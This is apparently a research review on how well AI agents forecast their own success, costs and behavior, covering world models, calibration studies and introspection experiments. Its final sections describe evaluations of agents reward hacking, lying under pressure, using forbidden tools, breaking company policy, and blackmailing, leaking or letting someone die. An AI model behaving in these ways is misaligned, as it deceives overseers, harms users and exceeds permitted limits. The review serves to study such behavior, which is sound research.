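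Model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns partly from simulated experience, has a similar theory for errors about the world. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) considers simulations of k steps that branch off from real situations, and bounds how much worse the agent could do in reality than in simulation. The survey *World Models* (2026) summarizes the result as a gap that grows linearly with both k and the simulator's error per step. Taken literally, the first version of the bound in the 2019 paper is best when k is 0, which would mean never using the simulator. A second version does justify using it, but requires the simulator's error on the agent's current behavior rather than on the behavior that produced the training data. In the paper's measurements, this error rises as the agent's current behavior moves further from the behavior that produced the data.

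Errors can grow faster when actions are continuous, as with a robot's motor commands. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs a case in which small differences grow exponentially. But when *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models of simple physical systems, only one showed exponential error growth. Errors shrank in a task with a spinning object, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

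Errors often compound more slowly than the bounds allow, for several reasons. The bounds have to cover environments where an agent can't recover from a single mistake, but an agent that opens the wrong file can usually just open another. Many errors, such as a wrong line number in a predicted error message, have no important effect. Errors may also cluster. If a model mispredicts 10% of steps independently, about 35% of its ten-step simulations will be error-free. If the same number of errors all fall in a tenth of the simulations, 90% will be error-free.

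### Language models as world models

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, gave GPT-4 the state of a simple text game and an action, and asked for the next state. When the state changed, GPT-4 was right at most 59.9% of the time. It predicted an action's direct effects, such as a sink turning on, better than the changes that followed in the environment, such as a cup in the sink filling with water. Its best scores were 77.1% for direct effects and 49.7% for the environment's changes.

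Wang and colleagues project that accuracy would fall below 1% after ten steps, since 0.599<sup>10</sup> is about 0.006. But they didn't run ten-step simulations, and their projection assumes that errors are independent and that any error ruins the simulation.

Trained models have since become much more accurate. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on tens of thousands of trajectories per environment. Its predictions then exactly matched the environment's next response 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld (household tasks), 98.6% in SciWorld (elementary science experiments) and 79.1% in WebShop (an online store with varied search results). Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples instead of fine-tuning, scored 77.0%, 73.1% and 56.7%.

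A world model can also become less accurate as the agent improves. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), the share of responses that a fixed world model predicted exactly fell from 81% to 68% as the agent learned, presumably because the agent reached situations unlike those in the model's training data. A model that kept training alongside the agent stayed between 84% and 86%.

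To test longer simulations, Li and colleagues let agents act entirely inside the fine-tuned model's simulated world, then replayed their actions in the real environment. Because the agents chose their own actions, this test isolates errors in predicting the environment. On average, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents acting directly in the real environment in ALFWorld, 91% as often in SciWorld, and 67% as often in WebShop. If errors were independent, a model that is right 79% of the time at each step would get all ten steps of a simulation right only about a tenth of the time, so many of the errors in WebShop were probably harmless.

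These averages somewhat overstate how well an agent could predict its environment. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the world model received a full description of the starting state, which can include things an agent couldn't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The error for a particular agent can also be large even when the average is good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 46% of the SciWorld tasks in simulation but 66% in the actual environment.

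In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how predictions change with how far ahead a model predicts. They had eight models predict how small simulated worlds would develop over successive stretches of time. Their F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a model predicts a false change or misses a real one. Two other projects report accuracy by how far ahead the model predicts. In *PatchWorld*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) fed a language model's predictions back to it for up to five steps, and *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) covers simulations of more than 25 steps.

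| Source | Conditions | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Explicit rules, no feedback | 0.68 in the first stretch | 0.44 in the last |
| Chen and colleagues | Incomplete rules, no feedback | 0.27 in the first stretch | 0.04 in the last |
| Chen and colleagues | Incomplete rules, feedback after each action | 0.43 in the first stretch | 0.39 in the last |
| Bai and colleagues | Real actions supplied, predicted responses fed back | 0.64 at step 1 | 0.59 at step 5 |
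| *Masked Diffusion Language Models* | Ordinary language model, checks of the simulated state | 96.1% in the first 5 steps | 89.4% after step 25 |

The rows use different scores, so only the changes within each row are informative. The decline in PatchWorld may be small partly because the score measures shared words. "The drawer is open" and "The drawer is closed" describe opposite states but share three of their four words.

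In the World Agent tests, knowing the rules mattered at least as much as how far ahead the models had to predict. Models did worse in the first stretch without complete rules than in the last stretch with complete rules. They were also much better at predicting which rules would take effect than at predicting the resulting values. This suggests that a model might correctly predict that a test will fail even if it gets the error message wrong. When predicting the state of the world 48 time units ahead, models scored only about 0.15.

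### Whether simulating further ahead improves choices

An agent can also use a world model to choose its next action, by simulating several candidates and executing the one with the best predicted result. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, a web agent that does this. It uses GPT-4o to predict how a page will change after an action and, when simulating more than one step, which action would come next. Simulating one step raised the success rate on 100 real-website tasks from 26% to 37%. Simulating two or three steps helped less, but was still better than not simulating.

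Gu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the predicted actions. GPT-4o often predicted useful next actions that weren't available on the page it had just predicted, so every candidate seemed to lead toward the goal. This is largely an error in predicting the agent's own behavior, because the real agent could have chosen only from the actions available on the page.

With better information about the environment, a model can benefit from simulating somewhat further ahead. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *R-WoM* that WebDreamer's success declined when it simulated more than two steps. Their own system, which consults software tutorials while simulating, improved up to about three steps and then declined.

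More accurate predictions don't always lead to better choices. Bai and colleagues compared several world models by having agents use them to look one step ahead. The model that predicted the next response most accurately scored 0.85 for word overlap with the actual response, but agents using it completed only 63.5% of their tasks, compared with 74.4% for agents that didn't look ahead. Agents using a much less accurate model, which scored 0.57, completed 76.4%. To choose well, an agent needs to know how the results of its options differ, and a model can predict most of the wording correctly but miss that difference.

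Even a perfect simulation of the environment often doesn't help models act better. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of the environment before committing to them. Across four kinds of tasks, six models did worse on average than without the copy, two did slightly better and one did the same. GPT-5 was one of the two that improved, and its success rate at crossing a frozen lake without falling in rose from 77% to 89%. Many of the other models kept replanning without making progress, or misread the simulated results. Models that used the copy more had lower success rates, though they may have used it more on harder tasks.

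An agent can choose its next action by simulating one step, but predicting whether it will succeed requires simulating to the end of the task. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model predicts the agent's actions and their results up to the next milestone. This keeps the simulation short, but it predicts whether the whole task will succeed only if that milestone is the last.

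### What a fresh observation changes

After each real action, the agent can replace the environment's predicted response with the actual one. Errors in the parts of the environment it can see then stop accumulating. This is probably why scores in the World Agent tests hardly fell when models received feedback after each action. However, those models also chose actions, so the tests with and without feedback weren't identical. In WebShop, GPT-4o's replayed actions initially succeeded 56% as often as its real ones. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the figure rose to nearly 100%.

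For the same reason, reinforcement learning researchers often keep simulations short and start them from situations the agent has encountered. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), simulated trajectories become less realistic as they move further from those situations.

A model that forecasts its behavior before its first action can't use the environment's actual responses to correct the forecast. It also has to account for responses that may never occur. If the environment can respond in three ways at each step, there are 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 possible sequences of responses over five steps, and the model may act differently in each. During the run, it only has to handle the sequence that occurs.

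Fresh observations don't correct every error. In the repair example, the agent learns from the error message that the package is missing, but not how it will itself react, so an agent that wrongly assumes it would install the package still forecasts 60% instead of 35%. Some errors about the world also go uncorrected because the agent can't see them. For example, if an edit breaks a function that has no test, the next test run won't reveal the problem.

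An agent that recovers well can accurately forecast its chance of success without predicting the steps it will take. Suppose the agent in the example always installed the missing package and then passed the suite 90% of the time. Its chance of success would be 90% on every machine, so it could overlook the missing package and still give the right forecast.

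## Agents' forecasts of their own success and cost

An agent that can't recover from a mistake completes a task only if every step succeeds, so a small error in its estimate of its reliability per step can become a large error in its forecast for the whole task. Suppose a task has 100 independent steps, and the agent estimates that each succeeds with probability 0.99 when the true probability is 0.98. The agent's estimate implies a 37% chance of completing the task (0.99<sup>100</sup>), but the true chance is 13% (0.98<sup>100</sup>).

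| Steps | Expected success | True success | Gap | Expected ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 point | 1.01 |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 9 points | 1.1 |
| 70 | 49% | 24% | 25 points | 2.0 |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 23 points | 2.8 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.2% | 5 points | 21 |

The gap between the predicted and actual probabilities of success is largest, in percentage points, at about 70 steps. It then shrinks because both probabilities approach zero, although the ratio between them keeps growing. Overconfidence measured in percentage points therefore doesn't have to keep rising with task length, even if the agent makes the same error about every step.

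During the 100-step task, the agent's overconfidence shrinks if it notices its mistakes and grows if it doesn't. Suppose it notices each mistake immediately and lowers its forecast to zero. Halfway through, 36% of runs are still free of mistakes, and in those it forecasts a 61% chance of success. Its average forecast over all runs is then 22%, which is only 9 points too high, and by the end the gap is zero. If it never notices a mistake, it forecasts 61% halfway through every run and 100% at the end. Its overconfidence then grows from 23 points at the start to 47 halfway through and 87 at the end, even though less of the task remains to be predicted.

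### Forecasts for single coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues began with short tasks. They showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python problems and asked each model to estimate, without reasoning first, how likely it was to solve each problem in a single attempt. They told the models that failing a problem they had predicted they could solve would be a very serious mistake.

Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the problems better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank the problems better, but the Llama and GPT families did not show these improvements. Most Claude models still ranked the problems less well than several Llama and GPT models did.

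In a second experiment, models chose whether to accept each of nine programming contracts, offered one at a time. A model earned a dollar for a correct program, lost a dollar for a wrong one, and saw the result of each contract it accepted. Each contract was equally likely to be a problem the model could solve or one it couldn't. All models kept predicting success rates above 50%, even after repeated failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts and became more profitable, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Experience made some models more cautious, but most became only slightly better at ranking the problems they could solve above those they couldn't.

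### Forecasts after every tool call

For longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues used 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source software. After every tool call, the agent estimated its chance of eventually resolving the issue, and it gave one more estimate after submitting its work. For most of the ten models, the forecasts didn't improve as the agent learned more about each task, though the researchers had expected them to.

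| Model | Overconfidence during the run | Ranking of tasks during the run | Ranking after submission, compared with the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Fell substantially | Improved | Significantly better |
| GPT-4.1, o1, GPT-5.1 without reasoning | No substantial fall | Improved | Significantly better |
| GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning | No substantial fall | No steady improvement | Not significantly better |
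| Claude Sonnet models | Rose | Improved, then fell below its starting level | Not significantly better |

All ten models were overconfident throughout, and the reasoning models did no better than the others. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and it was the weakest at the tasks.

A changing mix of tasks can't explain why the Sonnet models became more overconfident. When an agent submitted its work early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward to all later steps, so the average at every step covered the same tasks, with the same true success rate.

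The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved and more slowly on tasks they eventually failed. They therefore got better at ranking solved tasks above failed ones at first, then worse as confidence in the failing runs caught up. This resembles the agent that doesn't notice its mistakes. An agent can usually see that it has found the relevant file, edited it and run some tests, but the tests that decide the outcome run only after it submits. If it has misunderstood the issue, each completed step can look like progress toward a correct fix. As fewer steps remain, the agent has less uncertainty about its future actions, but it is no more certain that its earlier ones were right.

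### Forecasts by a second instance of the model

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a separate instance of the same model make the forecasts. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that often requires changes to several files. Before the work began, the forecaster could read the code but not run it. During the work, it saw the trajectory so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished code change, or patch, and could explore the modified code.

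The table gives the average forecast at each point, with the AUROC in parentheses.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
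| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Gemini's forecast of 77% after the work is 55 points above its true success rate. The Brier score shows how costly such an error is. A forecaster that always said 77% would have an error of 0.23 on the 22% of tasks that succeeded and 0.77 on the 78% that failed:

0.22 × 0.23² + 0.78 × 0.77² ≈ 0.47.

A forecaster that always said 22% would score

0.22 × 0.78² + 0.78 × 0.22² ≈ 0.17,

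which is much better, since lower scores are better. Neither distinguishes one task from another, so the whole difference comes from calibration.

Gemini scored 0.65, worse than if it had forecast 77% for every task. Its forecasts varied, but the variation was almost unrelated to the outcomes. Forecasting 100% on a random 77% of the tasks and 0% on the rest would also score about 0.65 (0.77 × 0.78 + 0.23 × 0.22).

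The average forecasts fell as the work progressed, whereas the Sonnet models in the previous experiment became more confident. One possible reason is that the second instance was reading another instance's unfinished work and had been prompted to look for signs of confusion. The lower forecasts were closer to the true success rate in most cases, but they didn't reliably identify the failing runs. Claude's forecasts fell slightly more on tasks it solved (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points). By the 75% mark, its average forecast was 10 points below its success rate, and its forecasts ranked solved tasks above failed ones only about as often as chance would.

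Claude's average forecast of success rose from 17% to 61% once the work was finished. The final forecaster judged a complete patch rather than a partial trajectory, and a finished patch can look convincing. In one example, a model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

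Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating reduced the average forecasts to 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. In another example, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line change that added a field to a list. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the field out, and gave 25% to the patch, which also failed. But for GPT, the new prompt lowered forecasts by about the same amount for working and failing patches, so it made the model less overconfident without making it better at telling them apart.

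These AUROCs are imprecise because the sample contains as few as 22 successes per model. For example, GPT's AUROC of 0.62 for forecasts made before the work has a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.75. The overconfidence is much too large for sampling error to explain.

### When confidence becomes informative

In web research, an agent's confidence can become much more informative at the end of a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on two benchmarks of hard-to-find facts and one of expert-level questions. The agents could make up to 80 tool calls and stated their confidence at every step. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the AUROC of their stated confidence was at most 0.60 halfway through a run and below 0.70 at the 90% mark, but 0.85 at the last step.

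The agents often switched from one search approach to another, so their confidence halfway through could be about an approach they later dropped. In one run, an agent looked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, the last of which combined the clues. It then opened a page about Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 85%, then to 95% as it confirmed the answer.

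On the English-language fact-finding benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one detected change of direction, and the average was 8.5 per run. In the five steps before the last change, the correlation between confidence and whether the answer would be correct was below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. Li and colleagues found the same pattern among tasks of similar difficulty, so the pattern doesn't just reflect easy tasks having fewer changes of direction.

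The late improvement may be larger here than in the coding experiments because an agent can check a candidate answer against the clues, such as whether a person was a headmaster in the 1950s. A coding agent can pass the tests it can see and still fail the ones that decide its score. Consistent with this explanation, final confidence had an average AUROC of about 0.89 on the English fact-finding questions and 0.79 on the expert questions, where the answer is often harder to verify by searching.

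### Forecasts of token use

An agent can also forecast a task's token use, which affects its cost. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt each of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks four times. In separate sessions, the models inspected the code and could run existing tests, then forecast how many tokens a fix would take instead of making it.

The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output. Predictions with this correlation account for only about 15% of the variation between tasks. For input, the text a model reads, the highest correlation was 0.38, for Kimi K2. All eight models underestimated their use, especially of input. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as much on forecasting as on the task itself, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as much and still achieved a moderate correlation.

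The worked example in the prompt included a prediction of about 1.3 million tokens, which could have influenced the forecasts. When the researchers removed the example for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the underestimation got worse and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

Input is probably harder to forecast because the model rereads the accumulated conversation at every call. Suppose the first call reads 5,000 tokens and each call adds 2,000 to the conversation. The total input over n calls is

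5,000n + 2,000 × n(n − 1)/2.

The total input is 480,000 tokens for 20 calls and 1,760,000 for 40. An agent that expects 20 calls but needs 40 therefore underestimates its input by a factor of 3.7. If each call writes about the same amount, the agent underestimates its output by a factor of two.

Overconfidence about success may also make an agent underestimate how many tokens it will use. All eight models solved the same 230 tasks and failed the same 100, and they generally used more tokens on the ones they failed. The increase was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi K2. In runs that used many tokens, agents often reopened and re-edited the same files. An agent that expects its first fix to work has no reason to forecast this repetition.

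Bai and colleagues found that two runs of the same task differed by up to 30-fold in token use. On average over the tasks, the run that used the most tokens out of four used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest. This average covers 4,000 comparisons, from eight models on 500 tasks, so a few extreme ones barely affect it. The average difference might be larger with more than four runs per task, because extra runs can only widen the range.

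Chance limits how well any agent can forecast a single run, but the typical twofold difference between runs of the same task is small compared with the differences between tasks. The task that used the most tokens averaged about seven million more than the task that used the fewest. The study also averaged token counts over each task's four runs, which removes some of the chance variation. Poor forecasting therefore probably explains most of the error.

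Experts' rough ratings of how long a developer would need for each task may have predicted token use as well as the models' own forecasts, or better, although the experts knew nothing about the agent. The ratings had a Kendall correlation of 0.32 with actual token use. Kendall correlation depends only on ranking and usually gives lower values than the Pearson correlation used for the models' forecasts.

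### Token forecasts as less work remains

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of token use made before a task with forecasts made after each completed call. TokenCast is a small statistical model trained on records of past runs, but the researchers also asked the agents' own models for forecasts. These models predicted total token use before the task. After each call, they were shown the record of the run and predicted how many more tokens the run would take.

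The table shows GPT-5.4's average errors. The number in parentheses is the error as a percentage of the average amount it had to predict. The last two columns compare GPT-5.4 with a baseline that always predicts the median from past runs on the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Error at the start | Error after calls | Improvement on the median at the start | Improvement after calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
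| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 152,000 (32%) | 126,000 (44%) | 15% | 3% |
| Search-R1 (questions that need searching) | 36,900 (69%) | 24,200 (77%) | 18% | 3% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 7,400 (15%) | 5,800 (21%) | 24% | 16% |
| LongBench-v2 (questions about long documents) | 32,700 (4%) | 28,200 (7%) | 26% | 15% |

The error in tokens fell on every benchmark, but more slowly than the number of tokens left to predict, so the relative error rose. On the coding tasks, the average number left fell by 40%, from 476,000 to 286,000, while the error fell by only 17%.

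This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.4 got worse at forecasting, because the remaining use may be harder to predict. The median baseline's relative error on the coding tasks also rose, from 38% to 45%. But GPT-5.4's advantage over the baseline almost disappeared, even though GPT-5.4 could now see what had happened in the run and the baseline couldn't.

The run's record did contain useful information. On the same coding tasks, TokenCast's error fell from 144,000 tokens to 80,000, and its relative error from 30% to 28%. It was only slightly better than GPT-5.4 at the start but much better once the run was underway. After a call, its most useful inputs included the size of the last request, the number of unfinished items on the agent's to-do list and the number of calls since the agent last made progress. GPT-5.4 also had the run's record, but TokenCast had learned from past runs how such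 signs relate to later token use.

The models also gave ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. In tests on repeated runs of the same tasks, these ranges contained it 53% of the time at the start and 77% after calls. The ranges became better calibrated during the run but remained too narrow.

One run by Qwen3.8-27B shows how a small surprise can greatly increase token use. The model answered a question about a long document in its first call, but couldn't save the answer because the file already existed. It inspected and replaced the file, then prepared and checked its submission, which brought the run to six calls. Each call reread about 130,000 tokens, and the run used 787,000 in total. TokenCast had predicted 526,000 at the start and raised its forecast to 835,000 after the failed save.

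The figures for forecasts made after calls are averages over all points in a run, from the first completed call to shortly before the end. They show that the relative error was larger during the run than before it, but not whether it peaked in the middle or kept rising.

### Whether errors grow with task length

None of these experiments shows that forecasts get worse with task length after controlling for difficulty. Longer tasks are usually harder, and difficulty alone can make a model look more overconfident. Forecasts made during a run show how predictions change as a task progresses, not whether longer tasks are harder to forecast.

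A step's position in a run can also make an agent's forecasts look better than they are. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) studied an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model in three text environments (household tasks, text adventures and an online store). A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output distinguished steps in successful runs from steps in failed ones with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86. This probably works because successful runs tend to end early, so most late steps belong to runs that will fail. An agent that lowered its confidence a little at every step could therefore seem to foresee failure without using any information about how the particular run was going.

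After Hathidara removed the effects of step number and output length, the AUROC of the agent's stated confidence was between 0.48 and 0.53, close to chance. Training the agent's confidence against outcomes improved this, but mainly by helping it recognize which tasks it would fail. The agent still had more difficulty telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

The token forecasts don't show a consistent effect of length either. In the runs without a worked example, Bai and colleagues correlated the size of the error with the cost of the task. The four correlations, for input and output tokens in two models, ranged from −0.46 to 0.22. In the TokenCast tests, GPT-5.4's relative error at the start of a run was smallest on LongBench-v2, where runs averaged 771,000 tokens, and largest on Search-R1, where they averaged 54,000. Most of the tokens in a LongBench-v2 run come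 from rereading a document whose length is known in advance, and a typical run has only five or six calls. The total number of tokens seems to matter less for forecasting than the number that depend on decisions the agent hasn't made yet.

Ouyang and colleagues also trained TokenCast on shorter coding tasks and tested it on the 20% of tasks with the most calls. Its error at the start of a task was 7.8% larger than in comparable tests with a random mix of tasks. The increase is small, but it comes from a trained predictor, and the test doesn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

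A better test would lengthen tasks without making the individual steps harder. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) introduces a benchmark with families of tasks that require progressively more steps, but uses them to study why agents fail, not how well they forecast. Another option is to combine independent repairs, each of which an agent completes 90% of the time, and count the job as a success only if all of them work. The agent's true success rate would be about 59% for five repairs and 35% for ten. If it estimated 95% for each repair and multiplied correctly, it would forecast 77% and 60%. Larger errors would suggest that the agent also has trouble combining its estimates.

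## Whether the forecasts draw on knowledge of the model itself

An agent can forecast its own results correctly without knowing anything about itself. If a task is hard for every model, an agent can predict its own failure just by recognizing that the task is hard. For example, experts who knew nothing about the agents may have ranked coding tasks by token use as accurately as the agents did.

Researchers compare a model's self-predictions with cross-predictions, in which a second model predicts the first. If the first model does better even though the second has the same data, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider lacks. Under Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection, a model must report a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the first model's training data, would not report. Predicting that the second digit of its answer to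 9 × 4 will be 6 doesn't qualify, because almost any model would predict the same.

### The advantage on short answers

Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama's behavior, then repeated the experiment with examples of GPT-4o's behavior. They gave the model predicting the other's behavior these examples instead of the other model's full training data, assuming the examples would be about as useful.

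| Behavior to predict | Predicted by the model itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Whether Llama changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?" | 74.5% | 76.5% |

On short answers, GPT-4o and Llama each predicted themselves better than the other did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't remove the advantage. But GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

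The advantage disappeared when the models had to predict Llama's response to doubt, although this response only involves choosing a letter. This may be because a model changes its answer mainly on hard questions, which an outsider can also recognize.

On Introspect-Bench, a benchmark by Naphade and colleagues, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), without any training in self-prediction. But two of the four tasks don't involve predicting future behavior. In one, the model sees a response and picks which of five similar questions produced it. In the other, it guesses a secret word from clues written by another instance of the same model. It could do well at this just because it makes the same associations when writing clues and when guessing. The reported significance test doesn't separate the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the advantage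 is larger for predicting an opening word than for predicting a choice made after long reasoning.

Models may also have an advantage when explaining their own behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a separate model used explanations to predict a target model's behavior. The target's own explanations helped more than those from models in other families, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from the target seeing its own reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, also had an advantage. The other models could see the target's inputs and outputs when writing their explanations, so this test concerns explaining known behavior rather than forecasting a long run.

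### Whether similarity explains the advantage

Binder and colleagues chose to compare models that behave differently. This makes a model's advantage in predicting itself easier to find, because another model that guesses from its own behavior will often be wrong about the target. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) argues that a fair test should also include models closely related to the target.

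They tested 21 open-weight models without training them. In one experiment, they measured which of two nearly identical sentences a model gave a higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English. In another, they compared the probabilities a model gave two possible next words with its answer when asked which was the better continuation. Some of the models differed only in their random starting point, making them about as similar as two separate models can be.

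Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but had no further advantage in matching the model's own. Even within a single model the match was weak, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.25 on the sentence pairs.

This is good evidence against a special advantage, but it doesn't rule out that models use their own probabilities. Suppose a model's answers depend only on its own probabilities plus noise, and correlate with them at 0.25. If a closely related model's probabilities correlate with the first model's at 0.9, the first model's answers will correlate with the related model's probabilities at 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The similarity between the models accounts for the whole difference between 0.25 and 0.225, so a statistical test that controls for similarity would find no same-model effect, even though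 the first model used only its own probabilities.

The data don't fit this account perfectly. After Song and colleagues controlled for similarity, the match was slightly better between unrelated models than within the same model. This suggests that the answers depended partly on knowledge of English that all the models share.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests a way to reconcile the two sets of results, which is that a model may predict itself better because it uses the same learned concepts to behave and to predict. Blandfort and Pawar found a possible sign of this in their development data. When models saw exam questions and predicted how another model would do, their predictions correlated more strongly with their own results (0.28) than with the other model's (0.21). They seemed to work through the questions themselves, whichever model the prompt named.

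If the model's immediate answer determines what it will do, working out that answer is still a good way to predict its behavior, whether or not this counts as introspection.

### Predicting the effects of changes to a prompt

Zeng and colleagues found that a model was not consistently better than other models at predicting how likely an edit to a prompt was to change its own answer. After training on this task, Qwen could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama could. An advantage for self-prediction did appear when they compared Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B.

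Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied edits that affect naturally occurring behavior. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained models to predict whether such edits would change the models' own behavior. The predictions improved substantially, even on prompts from a source not used in training, but the researchers don't present this as evidence of introspection or privileged access.

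Karvonen and colleagues also gave an outside predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, three tools for reading a target model's internal states. None of the tools made its predictions better than those it made from the conversation alone. The tools often described both the edited feature and the behavior, but rarely the causal link between them. The target's internal states may therefore contain useful information that the tools didn't extract.

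### Predicting rates over many situations

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can accurately estimate how often they behave in certain ways. Their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, giving in to pushback, exam knowledge, reward hacking (here, choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points), lying under pressure and four kinds of agent behavior. They tested six smaller models and three frontier models, and counted each frontier model twice, with reasoning on and off, for a total of 12 entries.

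For each evaluation, the models predicted their own rate of the behavior under various conditions, such as different exam subjects. The researchers then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the average correlation between these predictions and the target model's measured rates.

| Information in the question | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
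|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 |

With the exact items, the average paired difference between the two questions was −0.03 (95% interval: −0.10 to 0.03), so asking about the model itself gave at most a very small average advantage.

The average of other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35 with the target model's behavior, higher than the target's own predictions did. Averaging favors the other models somewhat because it cancels some of the errors in individual predictions. In a more direct test, the researchers compared each model's predictions with every model's behavior. The predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior.

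Models didn't make special use of their own past results either. Given its measured rates under other conditions, a model predicted the remaining rates with a correlation of 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28. The average paired difference was 0.10 in the analyst's favor, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.19. Claude might be better at reading such records, so each of the six smaller models also read its own record and those of the others. On average, they predicted as well from the other models' records as from their own.

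These results mean more for some evaluations than for others. On exam knowledge, largely the same subjects are hard for different models. The researchers estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation is specific to one model, which leaves little for self-knowledge to add. On whether an airline customer-service agent breaks company policy, they estimate that about 97% is specific to one model. That figure is an upper bound on what self-knowledge could add, because some of this variation may be impossible for any model to report.

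After controlling for the average behavior of other models, the predictions made from exact items still had a small positive correlation with the target's behavior (0.12, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.20), mainly on demographic bias and pushback. This could reflect some self-knowledge, or good judgments about the items that any capable model could have made.

### The evaluations of agents

The four agent evaluations are the most relevant to forecasts of long runs. The first, PropensityBench, tests whether an agent uses a forbidden tool under growing pressure. The second and third use τ²-bench (tau-squared), in which a customer keeps asking an airline agent for something that company policy forbids. One records whether the agent makes a forbidden change to a reservation, and the other records whether it transfers the customer to a human. The fourth uses scenarios in which an agent can blackmail someone,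 leak information or let someone die.

The table gives the correlations when the question included the test items.

| Evaluation | Model about itself | Model about AI agents in general | Average of other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropensityBench | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| τ²-bench, policy violation | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| τ²-bench, transfer to a human | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Blackmail, leaking and lethal inaction | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

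On both airline measures, forecasts scored 0.20 higher when the question was about the model itself than when it was about AI agents in general. This reverses the overall pattern and occurs where behavior differs most between models, so it might seem to show that self-knowledge helps with long interactions.

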